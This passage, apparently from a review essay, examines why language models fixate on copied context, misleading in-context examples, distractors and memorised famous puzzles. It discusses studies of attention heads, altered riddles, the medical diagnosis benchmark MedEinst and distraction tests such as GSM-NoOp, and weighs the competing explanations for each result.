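The set of heads also varies. Different kinds of fact needed between 30 and 110 heads. Five repeat searches on the capitals questions turned off between 60 and 96 heads each, and any two of these sets shared 32–55% of their combined heads. This overlap is far more than the 3–5% expected by chance, but the differences between the sets suggest that several groups of heads can do similar work.

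*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* comes closer to testing whether the heads cause errors. It uses six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and puts a true statement about something else before each question. The researchers score that statement as a possible answer, and the pull in the table is the average rise in its log-probability per token.

| Heads switched off | Pull of the statement | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Drop in points |
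|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% | 16.8 |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% | 14.6 |
| Heads shared across kinds of fact | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% | 10.7 |
| Heads chosen for each kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% | 8.6 |

The shared heads account for nearly half of the pull, though they are only 2–4% of all heads. But in the last row the pull has almost disappeared, and the statement still lowers accuracy by 8.6 points, so copying seems to explain about half of the lost accuracy. The base version of Gemma-2-9B, which was not trained to follow instructions, is an extreme case. The statement cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 7.8%, and switching off the heads chosen for each kind of fact raised it only to 9.5%.

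### Labels and the answers that a model considers

Copying can also limit which answers a model gives. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave small models eight labelled examples, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", and then a new description to label. When the examples had both "dog" and "cat" labels, Qwen3-8B labelled 86% of the dog descriptions correctly. When all eight examples had the label "cat", it got none right. Five other models scored between 0% and 12% on the same test.

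Eight "cat" labels in a row suggest that the answer is always "cat", so answering "cat" could be ordinary learning from examples. Liu therefore replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb), so that there was no single word to repeat and no sensible rule to learn. Four models still gave the five words a combined probability of 42–67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%.

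Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers. This looks rather like a mental set, since the examples keep the model from an answer it would otherwise consider. But a person who saw a barking animal labelled "vex" would probably also infer that "dog" was not the expected answer. Another of Liu's experiments counts against the idea of a complete list. When the examples used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", two of three models still answered "dog" for 44% and 46% of the dog descriptions.

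The effect of a correcting example depends on its position. One correctly labelled example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, just before the question, but had no effect when it came first. Someone working out a rule from eight examples would have no obvious reason to ignore the first and trust the last, so this result supports an explanation based on copying recent text. It does not rule out something like a mental set, however, since Saariluoma's chess players also used whichever short solution they had practised last.

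Liu also looked at what Llama-3.2-1B would answer if its processing stopped at an earlier layer. With eight misleading labels, the answer was nearly always right at layers 9 to 11 of 16, but always wrong by layer 14. The later layers seem to replace a right answer with a wrong one. However, accuracy also fell to 49% when the labels were mixed, so the misleading labels caused only part of the loss.

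Liu was less successful than Niu and colleagues in finding the responsible heads. In another small model, Pythia-1B, Liu took the output of four heads from a run with mixed labels and inserted it into a run with misleading labels, which restored 88% of the lost probability. But switching off the heads that contributed most directly to the wrong label did not help, and it reduced accuracy with mixed labels. Those heads seem to promote labels in general, and other heads can apparently do the same.

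The six models had at most 8 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions. Liu also tested two models that were. The examples misled both models when presented as plain text, but the usual chat format reduced the effect to 18 points in one and reversed it in the other.

### The strongest of many distractors

Entrainment concerns what a distractor adds to the answer. The competition half of this view concerns what it takes away from the evidence. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turn this into a theorem about a single attention step. They assume that:

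- One item in the context contains the evidence, and its score is never higher than γ.
- The N distractors have independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- If the evidence gets less than a share ρ of the weight, the model's accuracy is at most a₀, which could be the accuracy of a guess.

A single distractor with a high enough score can push the evidence below its required share. The threshold is

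b = γ + τ log((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly softmax favours high scores. The chance that one distractor stays below the threshold is Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all N do is that number to the power N, which gives the theorem:

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) × Φ(b/σ)^N.

For example, suppose the evidence has a score of 3 and needs half of the weight, and σ and τ are both 1. The threshold is then also 3. Suppose also that a guess is right 20% of the time.

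| Distractors | Average score of the strongest | √(2 log N) | Chance that none exceeds 3 | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 87% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 26% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.3 | Almost 0 | 20% |

Typical distractors are no stronger in the last row than in the first, but there are more of them, so one is more likely to get an unusually high score. The highest score among N distractors grows slowly, roughly as √(2 log N). To keep the limit at 90% with 10,000 distractors, the evidence would need a score of about 4.2 instead of 3.

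The theorem greatly understates the problem because it counts only the strongest distractor, whereas softmax adds up all of them. In the example, the evidence contributes exp(3), or about 20, to the total. A hundred distractors contribute about 1.65 each on average, or 165 together. The evidence therefore gets about 11% of the weight, less than the half it needs, even though the theorem still allows 90% accuracy.

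Ghaffari and colleagues mention this dilution as a second way to fail, but the theorem does not cover it. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the evidence's lead over the distractors must grow with log N, not with its square root, to keep a fixed share of attention. In the example, the evidence would need a score of about 5.1 with 100 distractors and 9.7 with 10,000. So if the theorem's other assumptions hold, attention over a long context should usually fail from the distractors' combined weight before any single distractor outscores the evidence.

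### How well the theorem fits

The experiments support the general idea of competition much better than they support the formula. Ghaffari and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to find a fact in a passage that also held several decoys, sentences of the same form with different values. It was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight out of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Two errors in ten could easily be chance, and the theorem does not predict a plateau at such a high level. The fitted curve reproduces the plateau by setting a₀ to 78%, but a model choosing at random among several values would do far worse. All the wrong answers were decoys, which suggests that the decoys were competing with the right value.

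The researchers also examined attention inside two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, and found that the distractors' scores were not normally distributed. They still consider the √(2 log N) rule useful because it was close to the highest scores they measured. In Llama, these averaged 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 with 20, 50 and 100 distractors, compared with 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04 from the rule. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the rule is an approximation that is too high at these sizes, where normally distributed scores would give 1.87, 2.25 and 2.51.

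The number of distractors often made little or no difference. The Gemma model found a secret code in every trial with up to 400 sentences of ordinary filler, but its accuracy fell by a third when fifty distractors included one decoy worded like the evidence. GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions about Wikipedia passages fell only from 66% to 57% as the number of passages grew from about 29 to about 3,700.

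Ghaffari and colleagues reply that N should be the number of distractors that seriously compete with the evidence. This is sensible, but it makes the theorem hard to test. If added text does no harm, one can always say it contained no serious competitors. A proper test would use attention scores to count the competitors before looking at the model's answers.

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) provides more direct evidence of competition. It measured attention scores in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that do most to retrieve information. The passage with the answer scored 2 to 3 points higher than passages on a similar topic, and 7 to 10 points higher than repetitive filler. The average difference between the two kinds of distractor was 5.83 points, and exp(5.83) is about 340, so one token from a similar passage receives about as much attention weight as 340 tokens of filler.

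Gao and colleagues tried to use this result by lowering the attention temperature from 1 to 0.9. If the evidence has the highest score, this should give it more weight and improve accuracy, but accuracy fell at every proportion of similar passages. They suggest that the model had adapted in training to a temperature of 1, which is plausible, since the change affects everything the model does with attention. A fairer test would train a model with a sharper softmax. One design discussed in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) multiplies the scores by a constant times log N, so that the evidence's lead grows fast enough to keep its share of attention as N increases.

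### Copied words and inherited methods

The main objection to this view is that models seem to pick up more than words. Cheng and colleagues found that in the Game of 24, new solutions resembled a wrong draft in structure even after the model had rejected the draft. It is not obvious how a higher probability for individual tokens could produce this resemblance.

One reply is that copying a few tokens can also reproduce some of a draft's structure. In the earlier example, the wrong draft was (8 + 4) × (6 − 3). A model that copies only "8 + 4" has to combine 12 with the remaining numbers, 6 and 3, so its solution shares a branch of the draft's tree and would look as if the model had inherited part of a method. The Game of 24 uses so few numbers that it is hard to tell copied tokens from an inherited method.

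Small effects on single tokens can also add up, because the log-probability of a phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the log-probability of every token in a five-token phrase rises by 2, that of the whole phrase rises by 10, which makes the phrase about 22,000 times more likely. A phrase that was very unlikely at first may still be unlikely, but the tiny percentages for single random words understate how much copying can affect longer passages.

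A different reply is that models copy meanings as well as words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that copy whole words and contribute to tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers switched off the separate heads that copy exact tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. If some heads can copy a word's meaning without its form, others might do the same for a step in a solution, though this study does not show this.

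Liu gives another argument that models copy templates. When the example labels were "very positive" and "very negative", models began their answers with "very" at least 74% of the time. When the label was just "positive", they almost never did. Liu says this rules out word copying because "positive" appeared in both cases. But "very" appeared only in the first, so copying that word would produce the same result.

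Copying explains why labelling a draft as wrong did not reliably help the models in Cheng and colleagues' study. Even with the label, all the draft's words remain in the context, where they can still make the same words more likely in the answer.

Copying becomes harder to distinguish from a mental set, though, as it is used to explain more behavior. A model that carried over an abstract method and applied it to new numbers would have something very like a mental set, whichever attention heads were responsible. The two views clearly conflict only when copying the words and reusing the method would give different answers, as in the jar problem with renamed jars.

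### Small models and short answers

Most of this evidence comes from small models that had to produce a word or a short label. Reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer, and they can correct mistakes along the way. Cheng and colleagues found that wrong drafts barely affected GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which is hard to explain if copying is an unavoidable result of how attention works.

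Defenders of the copying view can point out that entrainment also affects whole sentences and larger models. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* covers 26 models with up to 72 billion parameters and finds that whole sentences gain probability in all of them. On questions of opinion, the average log-probability gain per token in the Qwen3 family fell only from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in one about fifty times larger. A gain of 3.35 still makes each token about 28 times more likely on average.

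Two details weaken this reply. The researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, so their results don't cover long reasoning. Training in following instructions also greatly reduced the harm. A true but unhelpful statement cut accuracy from 79% to 45% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79% to 73% in the instruction-trained version. A model can therefore learn to ignore much of the distraction without any change to its attention mechanism, and the strongest current models have had far more training of this kind.

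Long reasoning could either increase or reduce copying. Each time the model mentions the distractor, it adds another copy to its context. If it writes down the right intermediate result instead, that result appears close to the answer, like Liu's correcting example when it is placed last. On this view, longer reasoning should help when it repeats the useful facts more than the distractor.

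## The view that fixation comes from training

According to the third explanation of fixation, a language model learns a response in training, and the text in its context only triggers it. On this view, models fail in much the same way as the chess players who missed the three-move win. Those players had done no practice problems, but they had known the smothered mate for years, and the position brought it to mind.

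This view can explain failures when the context contains only a question, with no earlier method to repeat or distractor to copy. Unlike the other two views, it also predicts that the better a model knows a famous problem, the worse it should do on a near copy with a different answer.

### Riddles without the trick

The 30 altered riddles that Fascendini and colleagues wrote are near copies of this kind. In the cowboy riddle they gave to models and participants, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, and his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so a model that brings up the horse's name is still answering the old riddle.

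Each model answered every item ten times. Average scores were 85% on the real riddles and 51% on the altered ones, but they varied widely from model to model. The second column of the table gives the share of the real riddles that each model could recite almost word for word.

| Model | Riddles recited | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
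| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 63 points on the altered riddles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10. In 91% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick.

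People did better on the altered riddles than on the real ones, but the comparison is not quite fair to the models. The researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle, though this affected only 8 of 600 trials. The remaining participants had no remembered answer to get stuck on. Someone who already knew the cowboy riddle might well make the same mistake as the models and mention the horse.

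The study's main limitation is that no model ran with extended reasoning. The prompt also asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to reconsider. The results therefore mostly show which answer a model produces first. The chess Grand Masters also thought of the familiar mate first, and found the better one a few seconds later.

### Remembered riddles

Fascendini and colleagues tested which riddles the models knew by giving them the first 40% of the words of each real riddle and asking them to continue it exactly. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo). There were others that no model could complete.

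The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on the real riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. Starting from the average scores, this would raise accuracy on the real riddle from 85% to 89% and lower accuracy on the altered one from 51% to 44%.

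This is the study's best evidence for the training view. If good recall only reflected a strong model or an easy riddle, it should predict success on both versions.

However, a 7-point fall is small compared with the 34-point gap between real and altered riddles. Exact recall may be too strict a measure, since Qwen3.5 paraphrased many riddles closely but could recite only one. Models may also have learned that riddles have tricks, so they look for one even in a riddle they have never seen.

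Memorizing a riddle doesn't always stop a model from solving an altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered ones. This may be because newer models have trained on altered puzzles, a set of which Sean Williams and James Huckle published in 2024.

### The same logic in different words

A model might also fail an altered puzzle because it can't do the reasoning. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* with 97 well-known puzzles that they had made trivial.

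In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by either 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, the other two colours must both fall to zero, so their difference must be 0. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can't bring any of these to 0.

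The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can then pair off and all turn maroon.

For 64 of the trivial puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic and a new setting. For example, they changed a puzzle about chameleons to one about football fans, with 31 for Spurs, 31 for Arsenal and 49 for Chelsea. Every model did better on the reworded puzzles than on the trivial puzzles with the familiar wording. The familiar wording therefore seems to have blocked the solution in some of the failures. This is stronger evidence than the riddles provide, because it shows that the models could often do the reasoning.

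### Conditions that models overrule

The altered riddles differ from the originals by a few easily missed words. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used changes that are harder to overlook. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, has 84 altered maths problems, mostly from competitions, and 80 puzzles adapted from ten classics.

One of the classics is Fibonacci's puzzle about a pair of rabbits whose descendants multiply every month. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and gave the usual growing sequence.

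Four of the models can run with extended reasoning on or off. The table gives their accuracy on the puzzles and on the 34 problems altered from the AIME, an American maths competition.

| Model | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | AIME, reasoning off | AIME, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 43% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 52% | 46% |
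| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 51% | 47% |

Fixation on familiar problems is therefore not limited to models that answer without reasoning first. However, the models tested date from 2025, and the study gives scores on the original problems only for Qwen3-32B, which solved 73% of the original AIME problems and 30% of the altered ones with reasoning on. For the other models, some of the errors could be due to the difficulty of the problems.

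Jang and colleagues describe three types of failure. In "interpretation overload", a model keeps reinterpreting a plain condition until it has changed the meaning. In "input distrust", it decides the condition must be a typo or translation error. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the conditions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

They also estimated how much of a model's reasoning followed the familiar solution. They converted each paragraph into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared it with the solutions to the original and altered problems:

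contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs.

Accuracy hardly changed until this ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. Models can apparently spend part of their reasoning on the familiar solution and still recover. The measure is rough, though, because solutions to two similar problems share much of their vocabulary.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. In one classic puzzle, three ants sit at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants go clockwise and can't collide, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4.

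The leading models solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 got 60% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%, while five small open-weight models got between 22% and 50%. Here the reasoning models did better, but o3 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways, so comparing them is less informative than comparing one model with reasoning on and off.

The two main failures the researchers name are "phantom recall", in which a model repeats a stock solution that no longer fits, and needless elaboration. They also classified individual steps in the small models' reasoning and found that about half were sound, while 25–35% reached a wrong conclusion from either a right or a wrong premise. We can learn little about fixation from this breakdown, since ordinary bad reasoning would produce the same kinds of step.

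### A diagnosis that no longer fits

Famous puzzles are a narrow test, because few people need help solving them. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for the Einstellung effect in medical diagnosis, using 5,383 pairs of cases that cover 49 diseases. The cases in each pair are nearly identical, but a small difference in the evidence changes the correct diagnosis.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man has sudden chest pain, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. In the first case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the diagnosis is another one. In the second, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lungs. A model that diagnoses a collapsed lung in both cases has been misled.

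The paper's main measure, the bias trap rate, is how often a model that correctly diagnoses the first patient in a pair gives the second patient the same diagnosis. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's other scores.

| Model | First case correct | Repeated the first diagnosis | Changed to the correct one | Gave another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
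| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

A trap rate of 50% can occur without any fixation. Suppose a model narrows each case down to the same two diagnoses and then picks one at random. It gets half of the first cases right, and in half of those pairs it repeats the diagnosis on the second case. This is another form of the selection trap, because a single correct answer to the first case may be luck.

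When the models chose one of the two diagnoses for the second patient, GPT-5 repeated the first diagnosis 64% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But they may simply have overlooked the changed detail and judged both cases alike. The researchers also chose cases in which the two diagnoses were almost equally likely, so it isn't clear that the first is the more familiar one.

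Scoring the pairs in the opposite direction would help distinguish these explanations. This means taking the second cases that a model gets right and counting how often it gives the same diagnosis for the first case. If training pulls models towards common diseases, most errors should be in favour of those diseases, whereas if models just miss details, errors should be about equally frequent in both directions.

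Chen and colleagues examined how models handled the decisive evidence. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned this evidence ("blindness"). In 43% it mentioned the evidence but did not analyse it enough ("underthinking"), and in 22% it explained the evidence away ("overthinking"). Blindness resembles the behaviour of the chess players who hardly looked at the squares that mattered.

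Poorly written cases probably don't explain the errors. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96% of them.

### Ambiguity and typing errors

Critics can object that the altered puzzles are unfair. "How is this possible?" is a strange question to ask about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, so a sensible reader might look for a hidden meaning. Some alterations also leave the old answer valid. In this puzzle, the horse could still be called Sunday.

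Fascendini and colleagues dealt with this by scoring every answer twice. The strict rule, which they planned in advance, accepts only the intended answer. The permissive rule also accepts other answers that make sense, including the horse called Sunday. Their main results use the permissive rule, which favors the models. Under that rule, the odds of a right answer were about 11 times higher on real riddles than on altered ones, compared with about 14 times higher under the strict rule.

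Under the permissive rule, the altered cowboy riddle becomes a critical problem, so the type of answer is more informative than accuracy. Models looked for a trick in about half of their answers to altered riddles, and only about a tenth of the answers that did so were right, even under the permissive rule.

But the list of accepted answers is incomplete. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the only accepted explanation is that there are four people. But three people could also have one fish each, with one left over. Flaws like this probably account for some of the models' errors, though people usually gave the plain answer to the same items.

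A related objection is that the model assumes a typing error and helpfully answers the question it thinks the user meant. This can be reasonable. Suppose people pose the original riddle o times for every t times that they pose the altered one on purpose, and a share s of the originals contain exactly the slip that produces the altered version. The odds that a given altered riddle is a slip are then

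o × s / t.

If the original puzzle is 1,000 times as common as the altered version, and one copy of the original in 200 contains a typo that produces the altered wording, the odds are 5 to 1 that the wording is a typo. That might justify reading "Monday" as "Sunday". But hardly anyone types "permanently infertile" by accident, so the argument doesn't apply to the rabbit puzzle.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested the objection with 158 simple Chinese problems, each paired with an altered version. In one altered problem, two cars drive away from each other, and the question is when they will meet. Models scored 52 points lower on average on the altered problems than on the originals. When the researchers told the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally, the gap shrank only to 47 points. The reasoning model o1 gained more than most,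 rising from 30% to 41% on the altered problems, but this was still far below its 86% on the originals.

Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B similar assurances. With the most helpful wording, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 43%, which closed about a third of the gap with the original problems. Treating the alterations as typing errors therefore seems to explain some of the failures but probably not most of them, although a model could also treat the assurance as unreliable.

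The variants in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' study are more open to these objections. The altered ant puzzle says that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", an odd phrase that one model explicitly took to mean picking a direction at random. In another variant, a man's dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet, and the intended answer is that the dog is bald. The researchers rewrote 43 open-ended variants to allow fewer answers. The rewritten dog variant asks whether a bald dog or a frozen river is more likely on a hot day. These changes help, but a test that needs them is weaker evidence than the chameleon puzzle.

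### Objects and their usual uses

Functional fixedness in people also comes from what they already know, so the training view suggests that models should have it too. The best-known early test is *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a set of 1,683 everyday problems designed to work against functional fixedness. One requires using a wine bottle as a rolling pin. GPT-4 wrote the problems and people checked them. About 78% were solvable, and most of those required an unusual use of an object.

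GPT-4 gave an efficient solution to 19% of the solvable problems and an unworkable one to 38%. In the 200 unworkable solutions the researchers analysed, the most common fault, at 42%, was using a tool in a physically impossible way, such as stapling tape onto broken glasses. This is nearly the reverse of the functional fixedness in Duncker's participants, who saw too few uses for a box.

People were slightly worse than GPT-4 at finding workable solutions, and Tian and colleagues suggest functional fixedness could be the reason. People still did better overall because GPT-4 rarely identified problems that had no solution.

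*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 14,000 tasks that require naming an object and identifying its relevant part and physical properties. For example, a key can open a sealed box because it has a hard, sharp tip. Models often chose a plausible object, but their scores fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part or property. They did much worse on rare uses than on common ones. The training view predicts this, since rare uses seldom appear in training text, but they may also be harder to work out.

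Neither test has a control condition like Duncker's empty boxes. Both measure how well a model finds unusual uses for objects, but a low score could come from a poor grasp of physics rather than functional fixedness. Showing functional fixedness would require presenting the same problem in two forms, with the object's usual role prominent in only one.

### Models that have read about the candle problem

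Duncker's candle problem appears in many textbooks, so a model that tacks the box to the wall may only be repeating a solution from its training data. A right answer is therefore very weak evidence that the model can overcome functional fixedness. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people who know the problem, but they can ask participants whether they have seen it before and exclude those who have.

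For models, researchers have to look for indirect signs that a puzzle appeared in training. *CresOWLve* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro several versions of creative puzzles and asked it to pick out the original wording. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had probably seen many of the puzzles in training. In a control quiz with only rewritten versions and the option "none of the above", the model usually chose that option, which suggests it wasn't just picking the wording that sounded most natural.

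The candle problem can still test for trained fixation if an experimenter makes the trick unnecessary, for example by adding an empty shelf beside the door before asking how to put up the candle. A model that still suggests tacking a box to the door would make the same mistake as one that names the cowboy's horse.

Testing for functional fixedness requires unfamiliar problems. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) describes a task in which the usual tool is missing and the solver has to choose a substitute. The right choice might be a saucepan, because it is heavy, solid and flat. A screwdriver would be a wrong choice, although people associate it with the missing tool. A model that relies on which words appear together in its training text should pick the screwdriver.

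An experimenter could invent an object and describe it in half of the runs as a container holding the other materials, and in the other half only by its shape and what it is made of. The model can't have read the answer, so a lower success rate with the first description would be much closer to Duncker's result.

### Trained habits and sets formed in the context

The training view explains the riddles and chameleons better than either rival view, but it does not easily explain the evidence for those two views. Models given a wrong draft in the Game of 24 wrote solutions that resembled that particular draft, and they couldn't have learned in training which draft they would be given. A stored answer also doesn't explain why the random word "Promotion" becomes more likely in a reply about mangoes.

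The useful version of the training view is the narrow claim that a particular kind of problem triggers a response the model learned for it. Defenders of the view can reply that models also learn in training to copy text and follow examples. This is true, but including those behaviors makes the view too broad to test, because everything a model does depends on its training.

That claim and the mental-set view lead to different predictions.

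| Change | Trained habit | Set formed in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Remove earlier examples and attempts | The failure remains | The failure disappears |
| Reword a famous problem and keep its logic | The failure weakens | The failure remains if the practised method still seems to apply |
| Have the model practise a newly invented method | No reason to expect a failure | The model misses simpler methods |
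| Remove the famous problem from the training data | The failure weakens | Little change |

The second row is the design Malek and colleagues used, and their results favour a trained habit. The third row is the water-jar test with new numbers. A full experiment would combine the two by giving models both famous and new problems, each with and without practice on a misleading method. If practice does more harm on the famous problems, the context is probably strengthening a trained response as well as creating a new one.

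The experiment in the last row would provide the most direct evidence. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same text, except that only one copy's text includes the famous riddles, and then test both on the altered versions. The evidence from recall is only correlational, but a difference in how the two copies perform would show that learning a riddle causes the failure on its altered version.

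## Which irrelevant content does harm, and how much

The three explanations predict harm from different kinds of content. If words in the context compete for a model's attention, any added text should do some harm, and text that resembles the useful part should do more. If the model forms a mental set, harm should come mainly from text that suggests a method. If fixation comes from training, the harmful text should resemble text that usually called for a particular response in the training data.

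Researchers have added irrelevant text to problems from school arithmetic to graduate economics. Text unrelated to the problem usually does a little harm, and text that resembles it usually does more. But the effect ranges from nothing to more than 60 points, and flaws in the tests probably explain some of the largest figures.

### One extra sentence

GSM-IC, which Shi and colleagues made from problems like the one about Maria's soap, adds a single sentence to a school maths problem. In another of its problems, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The extra sentence might say that Jeanne's neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day, or give the shoe size of someone called Jack.

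The researchers varied the sentence's topic, the person it mentions and the size of its number. The table gives the accuracy of Codex, an older OpenAI model, when it reasoned step by step.

| What varied | More harmful version | Less harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Related to the problem: 63% | Unrelated: 81% |
| Person | Connected to someone in the problem: 68% | A stranger: 77% |
| Number | Similar in size to the problem's numbers: 70% | Much larger or smaller: 75% |

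Codex solved 95% of the original problems. Adding a sentence on a related topic lowered that by about 32 points, and adding one on an unrelated topic lowered it by about 14. Both drops are probably a little too large because the researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompts could solve, a mild form of the selection trap. Some of those solutions may have depended on the exact wording, so even a harmless change would have made Codex fail a few of the problems.

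*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) introduced a harder test, GSM-NoOp, in which the extra clause is about the things being counted. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

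| Model | Without the extra clause | With it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

Many smaller models did even worse, and Phi-3-mini lost 63 points. Some of these figures may be wrong, because the paper's table lists identical scores for Llama-3-8B and its instruction-trained version both with the clause (18.6) and without it (74.6), although the two models differ by 13 points on the original problems.

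The paper is better known for a different claim, that models do worse when only the names and numbers in a problem change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested this on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The changed problems also had larger numbers on average, which makes the arithmetic harder. The retest did not cover GSM-NoOp, but the same criticism would hardly affect it, because GPT-4o scored almost the same after the names and numbers changed and lost 32 points only when the extra clause was added.

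### Adding more distractors

Adding one irrelevant sentence to each problem can't show how harm grows with the number of distractors. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces GSM-DC, a test in which a program controls both the distractors and the length of the solution.

The program first draws a graph whose points are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities determine others. It picks a path of two to five steps that leads to the answer. It then adds distractors, which may depend on quantities in the path but never determine them. Finally, the program turns each quantity into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

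In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets, which makes 4 × (3 + 1) = 16 meat markets. The test keeps numbers small by using only the remainder after division by 5, so its official answer is 1. One distractor gives the number of T&T supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, and the other defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities in the solution.

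Because the program has the correct solution path, it can also check the model's working. A solution passes only if every equation is correct and uses quantities that the model has already worked out. On five-step problems, the share of Grok-3's solutions that passed fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. The accuracy of the models' final answers fell less.

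Yang and colleagues also conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems. They describe the error rate E with m distractors as

E ∝ m^δ,

where δ for Grok-3 rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The second number can't describe the step-by-step scores above. Grok-3's error rate with one distractor was 57%, and multiplying it by 15^0.49 gives 215%. The actual rise from 57% to 81% corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13.

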